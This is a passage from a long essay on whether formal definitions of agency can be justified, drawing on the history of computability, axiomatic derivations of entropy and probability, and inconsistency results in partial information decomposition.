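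A commenter called aysja answered by listing concepts that people had reached largely by thought, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter replied that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them.

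Information theory gives some support both to judging a definition by its theorems and to judging it by measurement. Shannon proved the coding theorem without experiments, and that theorem is a large part of the reason to accept his definition of entropy. But finding the entropy of English requires counting letters, and whether a real source of messages behaves like the one in the theorem is an empirical question. Agent foundations is in a weaker position because it lacks measurements and has no counterpart of the coding theorem to compensate.

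In reply to criticism, Altair said that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years he had no such claim to check, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Although nobody can test a theory that doesn't exist yet, problems with a definition can show up before anyone has proved a theorem with it. MacDermott and colleagues needed only a small grid and a laptop to find out how much their score depends on the choice of candidate goals.

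Another commenter, Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory because both study things that experiments can't reach. String theory studies extremely high energies, and agent foundations studies idealised superintelligent systems. Altair said this was a misconception, and that he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see some of these predictions, and said the field's persistent failure to produce them made him doubt that its idealised models were relevant to real systems.

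Wyeth offered one example involving the universal distribution, an idealised rule for prediction that gives a sequence a higher probability if a short program can generate it. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at approximating this rule just from the sequence in their prompt, without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. He described the evidence as very loose, but the prediction came from theory, concerned existing systems and could have failed. It covers how a system learns about its world, which is one part of Altair's three-part agent, and doesn't test any definition of planning or values.

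## The case from agreement between independent definitions

In the 1930s, logicians defined "computable" in three ways that looked nothing alike, then proved that all three definitions cover the same functions. Many people find this reassuring, because a concept seems less likely to be made up if researchers reach it from different starting points. Altair takes the theory of computation as a model for a theory of agents, so it matters how much this agreement persuaded people at the time and whether definitions of agency show any sign of it.

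### Three definitions of "computable"

People have used fixed procedures to calculate since antiquity. With Euclid's method, for example, anyone can find the largest common divisor of two numbers without any insight. But until the 1930s nobody had an exact account of what such procedures can calculate.

Alonzo Church's account grew out of a notation for functions. He wrote λx[x^4 + 3x^2 + 2] for the function itself. Applying it to 2 means substituting 2 for x, which gives 30. Numbers are also functions in Church's system. The number 3 stands for applying a function three times, so adding 3 to 2 means applying "add one" to 2 three times. A function is λ-definable if some formula in this notation yields the right value for every number by substitution alone.

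Nobody designed the system to cover all calculation. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that as Church's student he struggled to find a formula even for subtracting one, and that Church had nearly convinced himself that none existed. Kleene found one in early 1932. It starts from the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeats one step, which drops the first number and adds a new last number one larger than the old one. The first four steps give (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5), so after four steps the first number is 3, which is one less than 4. Kleene went on to find formulas for one calculable function after another, and Church proposed that the λ-definable functions are all the functions that a fixed procedure can calculate.

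Kleene at once tried to refute this. Suppose someone lists functions f1, f2, f3 and so on, each of which gives an answer for every number. The function g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 differs from every function on the list. If a fixed procedure can produce the list, then g is calculable too, so the list leaves out a calculable function. This argument works against the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that build each value from earlier ones by a fixed number of nested repetitions. After 1923 these seemed to include everything calculable, until Wilhelm Ackermann published a counterexample in 1928. But Kleene realised that the argument doesn't work against the λ-definable functions, because no procedure can pick out the formulas that always give an answer, and he became a supporter overnight.

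According to a letter from Church, Kurt Gödel considered the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would try to prove that λ-definability included it. In 1934 Gödel gave a definition adapted from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if, from some set of equations, one can derive exactly one value for each number by substitution. For doubling, the equations d(0) = 0 and d(n + 1) = d(n) + 2 are enough, since they give d(2) = d(1) + 2 = d(0) + 2 + 2 = 4. Gödel wasn't convinced that this definition covered every calculable function either. In 1936 Church and Kleene published proofs that the general recursive functions and the λ-definable functions are the same.

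Alan Turing defined computable functions using simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape. He learned of the work at Princeton only when his paper was ready to send off, and he then added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly what Church's formulas define. His definition was therefore independent of the others, unlike Gödel's, which was a reaction to Church's proposal.

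### What a person can do with pencil and paper

In 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) supported his definition by asking what such a person could do, and proposed three limits.

- Finitely many symbols: if there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. The limit costs little, because people can write strings of symbols, as they do with large numbers.
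- Bounded attention: a person can take in only so many symbols at once. Nobody sees at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. One has to compare them bit by bit, perhaps ticking off the digits with a pencil.
- Finitely many states of mind: among infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Someone who has more to keep track of can write it down.

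Turing then split the work into steps so small that each changes at most one symbol or moves the person's attention a short distance. The person's state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step. A machine with one internal state for each state of mind can therefore carry out the same calculation.

The limit on states of mind is the easiest to doubt, and Turing showed how to avoid it. Suppose the person takes a break after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine the next step, so the argument doesn't depend on what a state of mind is.

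He also showed, as examples, that his machines can compute π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Like Shannon's axioms, the three limits are simple statements that a reader can accept or reject separately. But they are claims about people who calculate, whereas Shannon's axioms are requirements on a formula.

### Which argument carried the weight

Most of the participants gave Turing's argument more credit than the equivalence proofs. Gödel apparently accepted Church's proposal only after Turing's paper, and Kleene found Turing's version the most compelling because it aims directly at the goal. *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) collects several other verdicts. Gödel later said that Turing had established the definition "beyond any doubt". Church conceded that Turing's machines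 make the match to the ordinary notion immediately evident. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis also considers Turing's arguments pivotal to the thesis's quick acceptance.

The equivalence proofs still had some influence. The logician Paul Bernays wrote to Church that Turing's proof of equivalence had strengthened his conviction that the definitions matched the ordinary notion. Martin Davis, who had corresponded with Gödel about these events, told Kleene he thought the equivalence results, combined with Turing's arguments, had helped convince Gödel.

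In Turing's view, an equivalence proof extends the support for one definition to the other. In a passage that Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability*, he lists a proof of equivalence among his arguments, "in case the new definition has a greater intuitive appeal". Someone who accepts the argument about pencil and paper can then be just as confident in Church's formulas, which Turing found more convenient.

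Dershowitz and Gurevich consider agreement a weak argument by itself, and quote a question from the logician Georg Kreisel: "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" The primitive recursive functions show that such an error is possible. They can be defined by equations, or as the functions computed by programs that must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before starting it. These two definitions agree perfectly, yet both leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

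In 1936, Emil Post published nearly the same idea as Turing without knowing of Turing's paper. He objected to calling the proposal a definition, because he thought it was a discovery about the limits of human mathematical ability and that calling it a definition would blind people to the need to keep verifying it. He hoped it would eventually have the standing of a natural law.

### Squeezing arguments and axioms

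Agreement is much stronger evidence when one definition is clearly not too broad and another is clearly not too narrow. Kreisel applied this idea to logical validity in 1967, in what people now call a squeezing argument. Informally, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. For the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", he reasoned in three steps.

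1. If someone can derive the conclusion from the premises by the usual rules, the argument is valid, because each rule is plainly sound.
2. If the argument is valid, no mathematical structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
3. If no structure does that, someone can derive the conclusion by the usual rules. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930.

The implications form a circle, so derivability, validity and the absence of a counterexample all coincide. Validity must therefore agree with the other two notions, which are exactly defined, even though it has no exact definition of its own.

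A similar argument works for computability. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, so anything a Turing machine computes is computable in the ordinary sense. The argument also needs a condition broad enough to cover every procedure a person can follow, and a proof that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that meets the condition.

The four postulates of Dershowitz and Gurevich can serve as that condition. Church reported that Gödel had thought it might be possible to state axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculation and "to do something on that basis". The postulates are axioms of this kind.

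- A calculation passes through separate states, and each state determines the next.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, that is, a collection of objects with operations on them, and it makes no difference what the objects are.
- A fixed, finite description governs all the steps, so no single step examines an unlimited part of the state.
- Only operations that are undeniably computable are available at the start.

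They prove that any function on whole numbers that satisfies these postulates is recursive, and so computable by a Turing machine. Because the states may contain graphs, lists or drawings, the proof avoids a gap in Turing's argument, which assumes that people can turn whatever they calculate with into a line of symbols.

Anyone who thinks a person could calculate more than a Turing machine now has to reject one of the postulates. The first postulate rules out continuous physical processes and chance. The last seems the easiest to object to, because it uses the word being defined, though nobody disputes that adding one is computable.

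This proof appeared 72 years after Turing's paper. By then researchers had long accepted the definition and built a science on it, so a formal derivation from axioms had little to do with the precedent that Altair cites.

A squeezing argument for agency would need a condition that every agent meets, another that only agents meet, and a proof that whatever meets the first also meets the second. The theorem Altair hopes for has roughly this shape, since it would let us infer agent structure from good performance and limited size. Few people would deny that something with agent structure, as he describes it, is an agent. But not every agent meets the first condition. A bad chess player who rarely gets the outcome he wants is still an agent, and nothing in the ordinary idea of an agent limits its size. The theorem could still be valuable, but it wouldn't show exactly what the ordinary concept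 covers, as Kreisel's argument does for validity.

### Is agency like computation?

Altair bases his analogy in *Agent foundations* on the fact that computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made of. Once people had a useful definition, they could answer important questions about computation without checking their answers against reality. They even invented general-purpose programming languages before building computers that could run them. Altair doubts Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation, even though people around him could calculate. But he thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done it if they had needed to, because they had seen enough machinery to form the right concepts. He believes researchers today have comparable experience with agents.

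Altair also wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Commenters, including gjm, disputed this, pointing out that Turing's theory came before his practical work and answered a question in logic. *On Computable Numbers* supports them, and *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* says this question, David Hilbert's decision problem, inspired Turing's work. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about the history and was happy to have the point flagged.

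Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines whether any given formula of a certain logical language is provable. If such a procedure had existed, someone could have answered him by producing it, and everyone would have recognised it as a procedure. Turing showed that there is none. To do so, he had to rule out every possible procedure, including ones nobody had thought of, so he needed a definition of a procedure.

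The correction helps the analogy in one respect. The agent structure problem asks whether any policy can perform well without being an agent, so it also concerns every possible case and needs a definition for the same reason. But Hilbert's question had only one vague term, because logicians had already defined "formula" and "proof" exactly. The agent structure problem has two, good performance and agent structure.

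The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Altair suspects that computation is a one-off. Many intuitive concepts have resisted neat formal treatment, and comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is one of the exceptions. The history of logic gives this objection some support. Kennedy (2013), in *On formalism freeness*, discusses a 1946 lecture in which Gödel asked for provability and definability to receive the same treatment that Turing had given computability. Kleene had tried to get outside the computable functions by listing them and constructing a new one from the list, and Gödel called it a kind of miracle that this doesn't work. What a mathematician can prove still depends on the axioms he starts from, and 67 years after the lecture Kennedy was still proposing ways to carry out Gödel's idea for definability. If Turing's success is this hard to repeat for closely related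 concepts, success with agency would be surprising.

Another commenter, Bagiński, suggested that a theory of agents might turn out more like the study of complex systems. Researchers in that field can prove some neat results, but they have to observe or simulate many of the systems they study to find out what they do. Surprising observations also give them something to explain. Bagiński's example is Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived the law from the networks that distribute resources inside the body. Bagiński considers it an open question which kind of theory agents will need, and adds that the right one may be about something broader than agents.

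Altair also wants to define something different from what the logicians agreed on. Their equivalence proofs concern functions, and so only behaviour, whereas agent structure is more like an algorithm. Logicians still disagree about what an algorithm is. Moschovakis holds that algorithms are recursive definitions and that machines merely implement them. Dershowitz and Gurevich identify algorithms with step-by-step processes and deny that any single standard settles when two algorithms are the same. This disagreement may be a closer precedent for Altair's project than the agreement about functions.

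### Three test cases

We can check how far existing definitions agree by applying them to the same cases. The thermostat is the simple one from earlier. The bacterium swims straight while the concentration of food is rising and turns in a random direction more often when it is falling. The look-up table stores, for every possible history in a wide range of environments, the action that an ideal planner would take. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, though the original publications do not discuss every case.

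| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Perfect look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser: senses and acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because "its own agenda" is vague |
| Flint: moves from many starting points to a few target states, despite disturbances | Yes, together with the heated room | Yes, together with its surroundings | Yes, together with its environment |
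| Orseau and colleagues: a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does | Borderline | Borderline | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would act differently if its actions had different effects | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Probably not alone, but yes together with evolution | Yes, for changes that its rows cover |
| Altair: has a world model, a planning module and a representation of values | No | Probably not | No |

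No two rows are the same. The definitions disagree most about the look-up table. Altair does not count it as an agent, while Orseau and colleagues count it as the clearest agent of the three, because one short goal predicts behavior that would otherwise take an enormous number of entries to describe.

People disagree partly because they are defining different things. Flint set out to define optimisation, Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest useful class of agents, and Altair wants to describe an internal organisation. The agreement between Church, Gödel and Turing was informative because all three used "calculable" to mean what a person can work out by following rules. Two definitions can confirm each other only if they are attempts at the same concept, so Carnap's advice to clarify the informal concept before replacing it applies here.

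Altair's row closely matches the results of Bent's (2025) definition in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, which sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and maintain a representation of its surroundings that influences its decisions. The thermostat and the look-up table fail because they don't plan, and the bacterium probably fails for the same reason. Altair also excludes all three. But Bent drew these requirements from recurring themes in the AI literature, which has described agents in terms of models and plans for decades. If Altair's picture of an agent comes from the same tradition, the match is weak evidence that either is right.

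### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel of Google DeepMind and his colleagues argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices an observer makes. They consider four properties that agents are supposed to have and argue that each depends on such a choice. The thermostat can illustrate all four.

- A boundary: an agent is distinct from its environment. An observer can draw the line around the thermostat alone, or include the heater or the designers.
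- Being the source of its actions: whether the thermostat or the cold air turns on the heating depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- A goal: some goal fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a rule about which goals count.
- Adaptation: the thermostat follows one fixed rule all day, but someone who records only whether the heating is on will see its behaviour change with the weather.

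The argument fits several of the measures discussed earlier. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on a choice of reference machine, Orseau and colleagues' measure depends on prior weights for their hypotheses, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on a set of candidate goals. The system's behaviour doesn't determine any of these choices.

A quantity can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a reference frame, and physicists still measure it precisely. But they also have a formula for converting one observer's measurement of speed into another's. Nobody has a similar formula for judgements of agency, and for now the comparison with physics is mainly useful for pointing out this gap.

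Some researchers take the variety of definitions as a reason to stop looking for a single one. For example, ants that find food lay scent trails that attract more ants, and the trails fade when the food runs out. An economist can treat the strength of a trail as a price that directs labour to where it is most useful. A biologist can treat the colony as one organism that keeps itself alive, and a cognitive scientist can treat the trails as a memory. All three descriptions help predict what the ants will do, and each uses a concept of an agent that researchers developed to solve the problems of their own field. Pluralists see no reason why one of these concepts should replace the others, and Carnap would have agreed.

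Bent thinks the variety does harm. She cites two papers from one AI conference, one about language models that work together on medical decisions and another about systems trained by trial and error to play hide-and-seek. Both are about "agents", but we may learn little about one kind from a test designed for the other. She proposes combining the minimum requirements with five scales on which systems can differ, including autonomy and goal complexity. A pluralist could accept this as a standard for AI research without expecting biologists to adopt it.

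One reply to the pluralists is that the field is young, so it may be too soon to expect agreement. All the definitions in the table except Franklin and Graesser's have appeared since 2018. In 1934, Gödel dismissed Church's definition of computability and doubted his own, but by 1936 logicians had proved the two equivalent.

This reply has some force, but people have disagreed about how to define "agent" since at least 1995. Bent quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who wrote that year that the word defied attempts to produce a single accepted definition, and warned that it might become a "noise term". The logicians needed only about five years to agree. Their disagreement was also of a different kind, because nobody had found a function that one definition included and another left out. Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent and Altair's classify a thermostat differently,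 so no proof can show that the two are equivalent. People who agree on which question they want a definition to answer could still converge on one.

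## Do axioms single out one definition?

A uniqueness theorem can't settle a disagreement over definitions with someone who would have chosen slightly different axioms. Several lists of axioms exist for entropy, and some of them uniquely determine a different formula.

### Changing the weight in the grouping rule

Shannon's grouping rule weights the second of two successive choices by p, the probability that it takes place. If we used p squared instead, a second choice that takes place half the time would have a weight of a quarter rather than a half.

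As in Shannon's proof, write A(n) for the uncertainty about n equally likely outcomes. One can pick among six outcomes by first choosing one of two groups of three, or by first choosing one of three groups of two. The new rule gives

A(6) = A(2) + 2 × 1/4 × A(3)

A(6) = A(3) + 3 × 1/9 × A(2)

Both are the uncertainty about the same pick, so A(3) must be 4/3 of A(2). If we choose the unit so that A(2) is 1/2, then A(3) is 2/3 and A(6) is 5/6. The general pattern is A(n) = 1 − 1/n. For unequal probabilities we can reuse the die with three red faces, two blue faces and one green face:

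5/6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/2

So H is 0.611. The same steps work for any fractions, and they always lead to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

This is the simpler formula that doesn't satisfy Shannon's grouping rule. Physicists call it the Tsallis entropy of order 2. It satisfies the new rule, since 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.444 = 0.611. A weight of p to the power q singles out the Tsallis entropy of order q in the same way. These entropies approach Shannon's as q approaches 1.

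The proof is shorter than Shannon's. With his weights, both ways of grouping six outcomes give A(2) + A(3), which doesn't determine how A(2) and A(3) are related, so he also needed to require that H grow with the number of outcomes. Shannon's entropy and its rival are each the only formula that meets a certain list of axioms, so uniqueness doesn't favor Shannon's.

The weight of a quarter also has a good explanation, because the rival formula gives the chance that two independent draws differ. They can differ at the first choice, or both reach the second choice and differ there. The chance that both reach it is 1/2 × 1/2, or a quarter. So p squared is the right weight for comparing pairs of draws, as p is for calculating the average length of a message.

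The choice of entropy can change which of two distributions counts as more uncertain. Shannon's entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 1.357 bits for a pick among four outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the pick is more uncertain. The Tsallis entropy of order 2 is 0.5 for the coin and 0.48 for the pick, so by that measure the coin is more uncertain.

Many researchers use these alternatives. Niven counted over 1,000 journal articles on the Tsallis entropies and related work between 1988 and 2007. Beck defends them with the example of a physics student who learns much more by taking classical mechanics before quantum mechanics than in the opposite order. He argues that if the order in which people collect information can matter, the grouping rule isn't obvious. But the example also seems to count against Beck's own first axiom, which requires the measure to depend only on probabilities,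 because how much the student learns depends on what they are ready to understand. The argument about pairs of draws is a better reason to change the rule.

### Keeping only additivity

Another option is to weaken the grouping rule by requiring only one of its consequences, that the uncertainties about two independent events add up. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi studied the measures that this weaker requirement admits. Shannon's entropy is the average of −log p over the outcomes, while the Rényi entropy of order 2 is the negative logarithm of the average p, or −log Σ p². The sum of squares for two independent events together is the product of their separate sums, so taking the logarithm makes their entropies add.

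Rényi entropy of order 2 is additive but breaks the grouping rule. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the squares sum to 14/36, so the entropy is 1.363 bits. Calculating it in two steps with Shannon's weights gives a different value, 1 + 1/2 × 0.848 = 1.424 bits.

Additivity and Khinchin's other three axioms allow more than the Rényi entropies, a family with one member for each order, though Beck writes that they leave only this family. For example, the average of Shannon's entropy and the Rényi entropy of order 2 is also additive and meets the other three axioms. Getting the Rényi entropies alone requires a further condition, which Balsubramani mentions, that the measure be, roughly, some kind of mean of −log p.

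The Rényi entropy of order 0, usually called the Hartley entropy, is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, however unlikely some of them are. For a coin that lands heads once in a million tosses, it is 1 bit, while Shannon's entropy is about 0.00002 bits.

János Aczél, Bruno Forte and Che Tat Ng excluded most of these rivals in *Why the Shannon and Hartley Entropies Are 'Natural'* (1974). They required that the measure stay the same when outcomes are reordered or impossible outcomes are added, that it be additive for independent events, and that it be subadditive, meaning that the uncertainty about two events together never exceeds the sum of their separate uncertainties.

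The Rényi entropy of order 2 is not subadditive. Suppose two alarms each go off on a fifth of all days, but never on the same day. The entropy is 0.556 bits for each alarm, which adds up to 1.113 bits, but it is 1.184 bits for the pair. Someone who hears one alarm knows that the other won't go off that day, so the uncertainty about the pair ought to be less than the sum.

Aczél, Forte and Ng proved that only mixtures of Shannon's entropy and Hartley's meet all four requirements. An equal mixture gives 1.522 bits for the example with three outcomes. Requiring that a nearly impossible outcome make almost no difference to the entropy excludes Hartley's part.

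| Measure | Value for 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | Same choice in two steps, with Shannon's weights | Additive for independent events? | Subadditive? | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.459 | 1.459 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.611 | 0.722 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hartley | 1.585 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

This result helps people who want to derive entropy from axioms, because it reaches Shannon's formula without assuming the grouping rule, which Jaynes and Beck both found less obvious than the other axioms. Someone who rejects the formula must now reject one of the new requirements instead. A person interested in pairs of draws can easily reject additivity, because the chance that two draws differ has no reason to be additive.

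### Cox's derivation of probability

The grouping rule is listed as an axiom, so people who dispute it know what they are disputing. Some derivations also depend on unlisted assumptions.

The physicist Richard Cox wanted to show that any sensible measure of degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961) starts from two axioms. One is that the probability of a statement on some evidence determines the probability of its denial. The other is that the probability of two statements both being true depends only on the probability of the first and the probability of the second assuming the first is true.

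Cox illustrates the second axiom with the traveller Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that people could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. To believe this on his word, one has to believe that he wrote from memory and did not make it up. If he wrote from memory, one also has to believe that his memory was sound, and then that he or his informants had really seen the Ark.

The axiom says that some function F combines the degrees of belief. Suppose they are x for the first statement, y for the second given the first, and z for the third given both. We can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The answer must be the same:

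F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If this equation holds for all numbers and F is smooth enough, F must be multiplication on some scale. The choice of scale is a convention, just as the steepness of a staircase can be given as an angle or as the ratio of its height to its width. Together with the axiom about denials, this gives the ordinary rules of probability.

But the axioms guarantee the equation only for triples of degrees of belief that can occur in the problem. If the problem has finitely many possibilities, there are finitely many such triples, and F can take almost any values between them. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, gives an example he first published in 1999, with a finite set of possibilities. Its degrees of belief obey both axioms, and its functions for combining and denying statements are well-behaved, but no change of scale turns the degrees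 of belief into probabilities.

One can repair the theorem by assuming that the possible degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers. Halpern replies in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that this assumption requires infinitely many possibilities, so the repaired theorem doesn't apply to the many finite problems that interest AI researchers.

Cox's defenders answer that Halpern has misread the theorem's subject. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) argues that the counterexample assumes each problem may have its own way of measuring belief. If a single way must serve for every problem, one can't choose F to suit a particular finite set, because the gaps may matter in a larger problem. Shannon's proof similarly uses dice with as many faces as it needs, and this is generally accepted because his formula is meant for every distribution.

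That seems a fair reply for someone who wants general rules of reasoning. Giving it also means admitting that the theorem needs an assumption about the range of problems, which a reader could not find by judging Cox's two axioms one at a time.

### Maximum entropy

A similar dispute concerns the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the evidence. Niven observes that the case for this principle rests largely on axioms, which people can vary and dispute.

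John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the best-known derivation of the maximum entropy principle in 1980. They required that different ways of using the same information lead to the same result. For example, under their system independence axiom, if one has separate information about separate systems, it should not matter whether one handles the systems one at a time or together. They concluded that only maximising Shannon's entropy, or something equivalent, meets all their requirements.

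The alarms illustrate what the axiom does. Suppose someone knows only that each alarm goes off on a fifth of all days. Maximising Shannon's entropy treats the alarms as independent, so the chance of hearing both on one day is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. Maximising the Rényi or Tsallis entropy of order 2 instead makes that chance exactly zero, even though nothing the person knows connects the alarms.

Shore and Johnson's axiom excludes such a rule. But Jos Uffink argued in *Can the Maximum Entropy Principle Be Explained as a Consistency Requirement?* (1995) that they had used a stronger axiom than they had justified. If we know that the alarms are independent, every reasonable rule should respect this, and any of these rules will do so if we add independence to the evidence. In the example, we know nothing about how the alarms are related, and consistency alone doesn't require us to treat ignorance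 of a connection as knowledge that there is none. Uffink showed that the reasonable part of the requirements also permits maximising a Rényi entropy. In 2019, Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel likewise found that Shore and Johnson's axioms admit a family of entropies that includes Shannon's.

Uffink seems right that this isn't a matter of consistency. Even so, 4% is a much better guess than zero, and most people would agree after seeing the example. Here, that judgement about a particular case supports Shannon's entropy more than the general axiom does.

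### Axioms that admit the wrong measure

People had a working formula for entropy before they began to argue about its axioms. Partial information decomposition started without one. It was a response to the problem that mutual information doesn't show whether several sources give an observer the same information or different information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If both contain the same message, reading either is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both.

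In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed dividing the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what both sources provide (called redundancy), what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what they provide only in combination. The parts have to add up to the known amounts of mutual information, which gives three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. With three sources, there are eighteen parts and seven equations.

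Williams and Beer stated axioms for redundancy. The order of the sources must not matter. Adding a source must not increase the redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new source includes one that is already there. The redundancy of a single source must be its mutual information with the target. These axioms are at least as easy to accept as Shannon's, but they don't determine a formula, so Williams and Beer also had to propose one. Their measure takes the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each value of the target, then averages these amounts over the target's values.

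Now suppose the target is a copy of the results of two fair coin tosses. Before seeing either coin, an observer gives the result "heads, tails" a probability of 1/4. Seeing only that the first coin landed heads doubles the probability to 1/2, which counts as 1 bit. Seeing only that the second coin landed tails does the same, so the smaller of the two amounts is 1 bit. The other three results give the same answer, so the average is also 1 bit.

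The measure therefore counts 1 bit as shared by two independent coins. Each coin provides only 1 bit in total, so nothing is left for either to provide alone. The coins together provide 2 bits, so the remaining bit must be one that they provide only in combination. This is wrong, because each coin reveals only its own half of the target. Malte Harder and his colleagues objected that the measure does not distinguish between providing the same information and providing the same amount of information.

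### Axioms that conflict

Harder and colleagues proposed adding the identity axiom to block this result. It requires that if the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For the two coins, the redundancy must therefore be zero.

The axiom works well for two sources, but Johannes Rauh and his colleagues found that it fails with three. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger version of Rauh's proof. In the example, a third source is added to the two coins and records only whether they differ. The target is a copy of all three sources. Each source provides 1 bit, but any two sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. The sources provide 3 bits in total, so some of their information must overlap. If none of the parts can be negative, at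 least one pair of sources must have positive redundancy.

However, any two of the three sources determine the third, so the target is a relabeled copy of those two. The two are also independent, so by the identity axiom the redundancy of every pair is zero, which contradicts the overlap.

The argument assumes that relabelling the target doesn't change how much information the sources share. Rauh and colleagues used this assumption without stating it. Matthias and colleagues stated it. They also showed that the proof needs the identity axiom only for independent sources, and doesn't need Williams and Beer's requirement that adding a source never increase redundancy.

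One might blame the identity axiom, which somebody had added to deal with one awkward example. Matthias and colleagues therefore also proved an inconsistency between three requirements that each extend a familiar property of mutual information:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the sources or the target changes nothing.
- The redundancy about a pair of facts is the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second once the observer knows the first. This is called the target chain rule, and it resembles Shannon's grouping rule.

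Two coins are enough for the proof. Let the target be a pair of facts: how the first coin landed, and whether the coins differ. The second coin gives no information about how the first landed, so the redundancy about the first fact is zero. Once an observer knows how the first coin landed, that coin gives no further information about whether the two differ, so the redundancy is again zero, and the total is zero.

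In the opposite order, the first fact is whether the two coins differ. This can't be learned from either coin alone, so its redundancy is 0. Once the observer knows whether they differ, either coin is enough to work out how the first one landed. Both sources then provide the whole bit, and the total is 1. The same two facts therefore give a redundancy of 0 or 1 depending on which comes first.

Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier had earlier proved a similar result that also assumed the identity axiom, and they took this as a sign that the axiom is problematic. Matthias and colleagues showed that if no part is negative, the chain rule implies the identity axiom, so dropping only the identity axiom does not avoid the result.

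Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, found another conflict, which arises when an observer already knows one of the sources. For example, a coin C might decide which of two sources copies a target bit T. If C is 0, the first source copies T and the second is 0. If C is 1, the second copies T and the first is 1. C itself reveals nothing about T.

An observer who knows C gets information from only one of the two sources, so the sources share none. An observer who doesn't know C gets 0.311 bits from either source but only 0.5 bits from both together, so if no part is negative, the sources must share at least 0.123 bits. C carries no information about T, so none of this shared information comes from C, and it should remain when the observer learns C. But the redundancy calculated with C known is zero. Gutknecht proved that with three or more sources,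 no measure can keep every part non-negative and also make these two calculations agree in every case.

### What researchers gave up

According to Liardi and colleagues, researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and haven't agreed on one. Each lacks some desirable property. Williams and Beer's measure keeps every part non-negative but violates the identity axiom and the chain rule. The BROJA measure satisfies the identity axiom, keeps the parts non-negative, and can plausibly be interpreted in terms of decisions, but it violates the chain rule and covers only two sources. Artemy Kolchinsky's approach doesn't require the parts to add up to the total, and Matthias and colleagues object that the result isn't a decomposition.

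They also constructed a measure that drops the relabelling requirement, mainly to prove that the other requirements are compatible. Its values depend on the order in which one lists the facts in the target. They consider relabelling the hardest requirement to abandon, because a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

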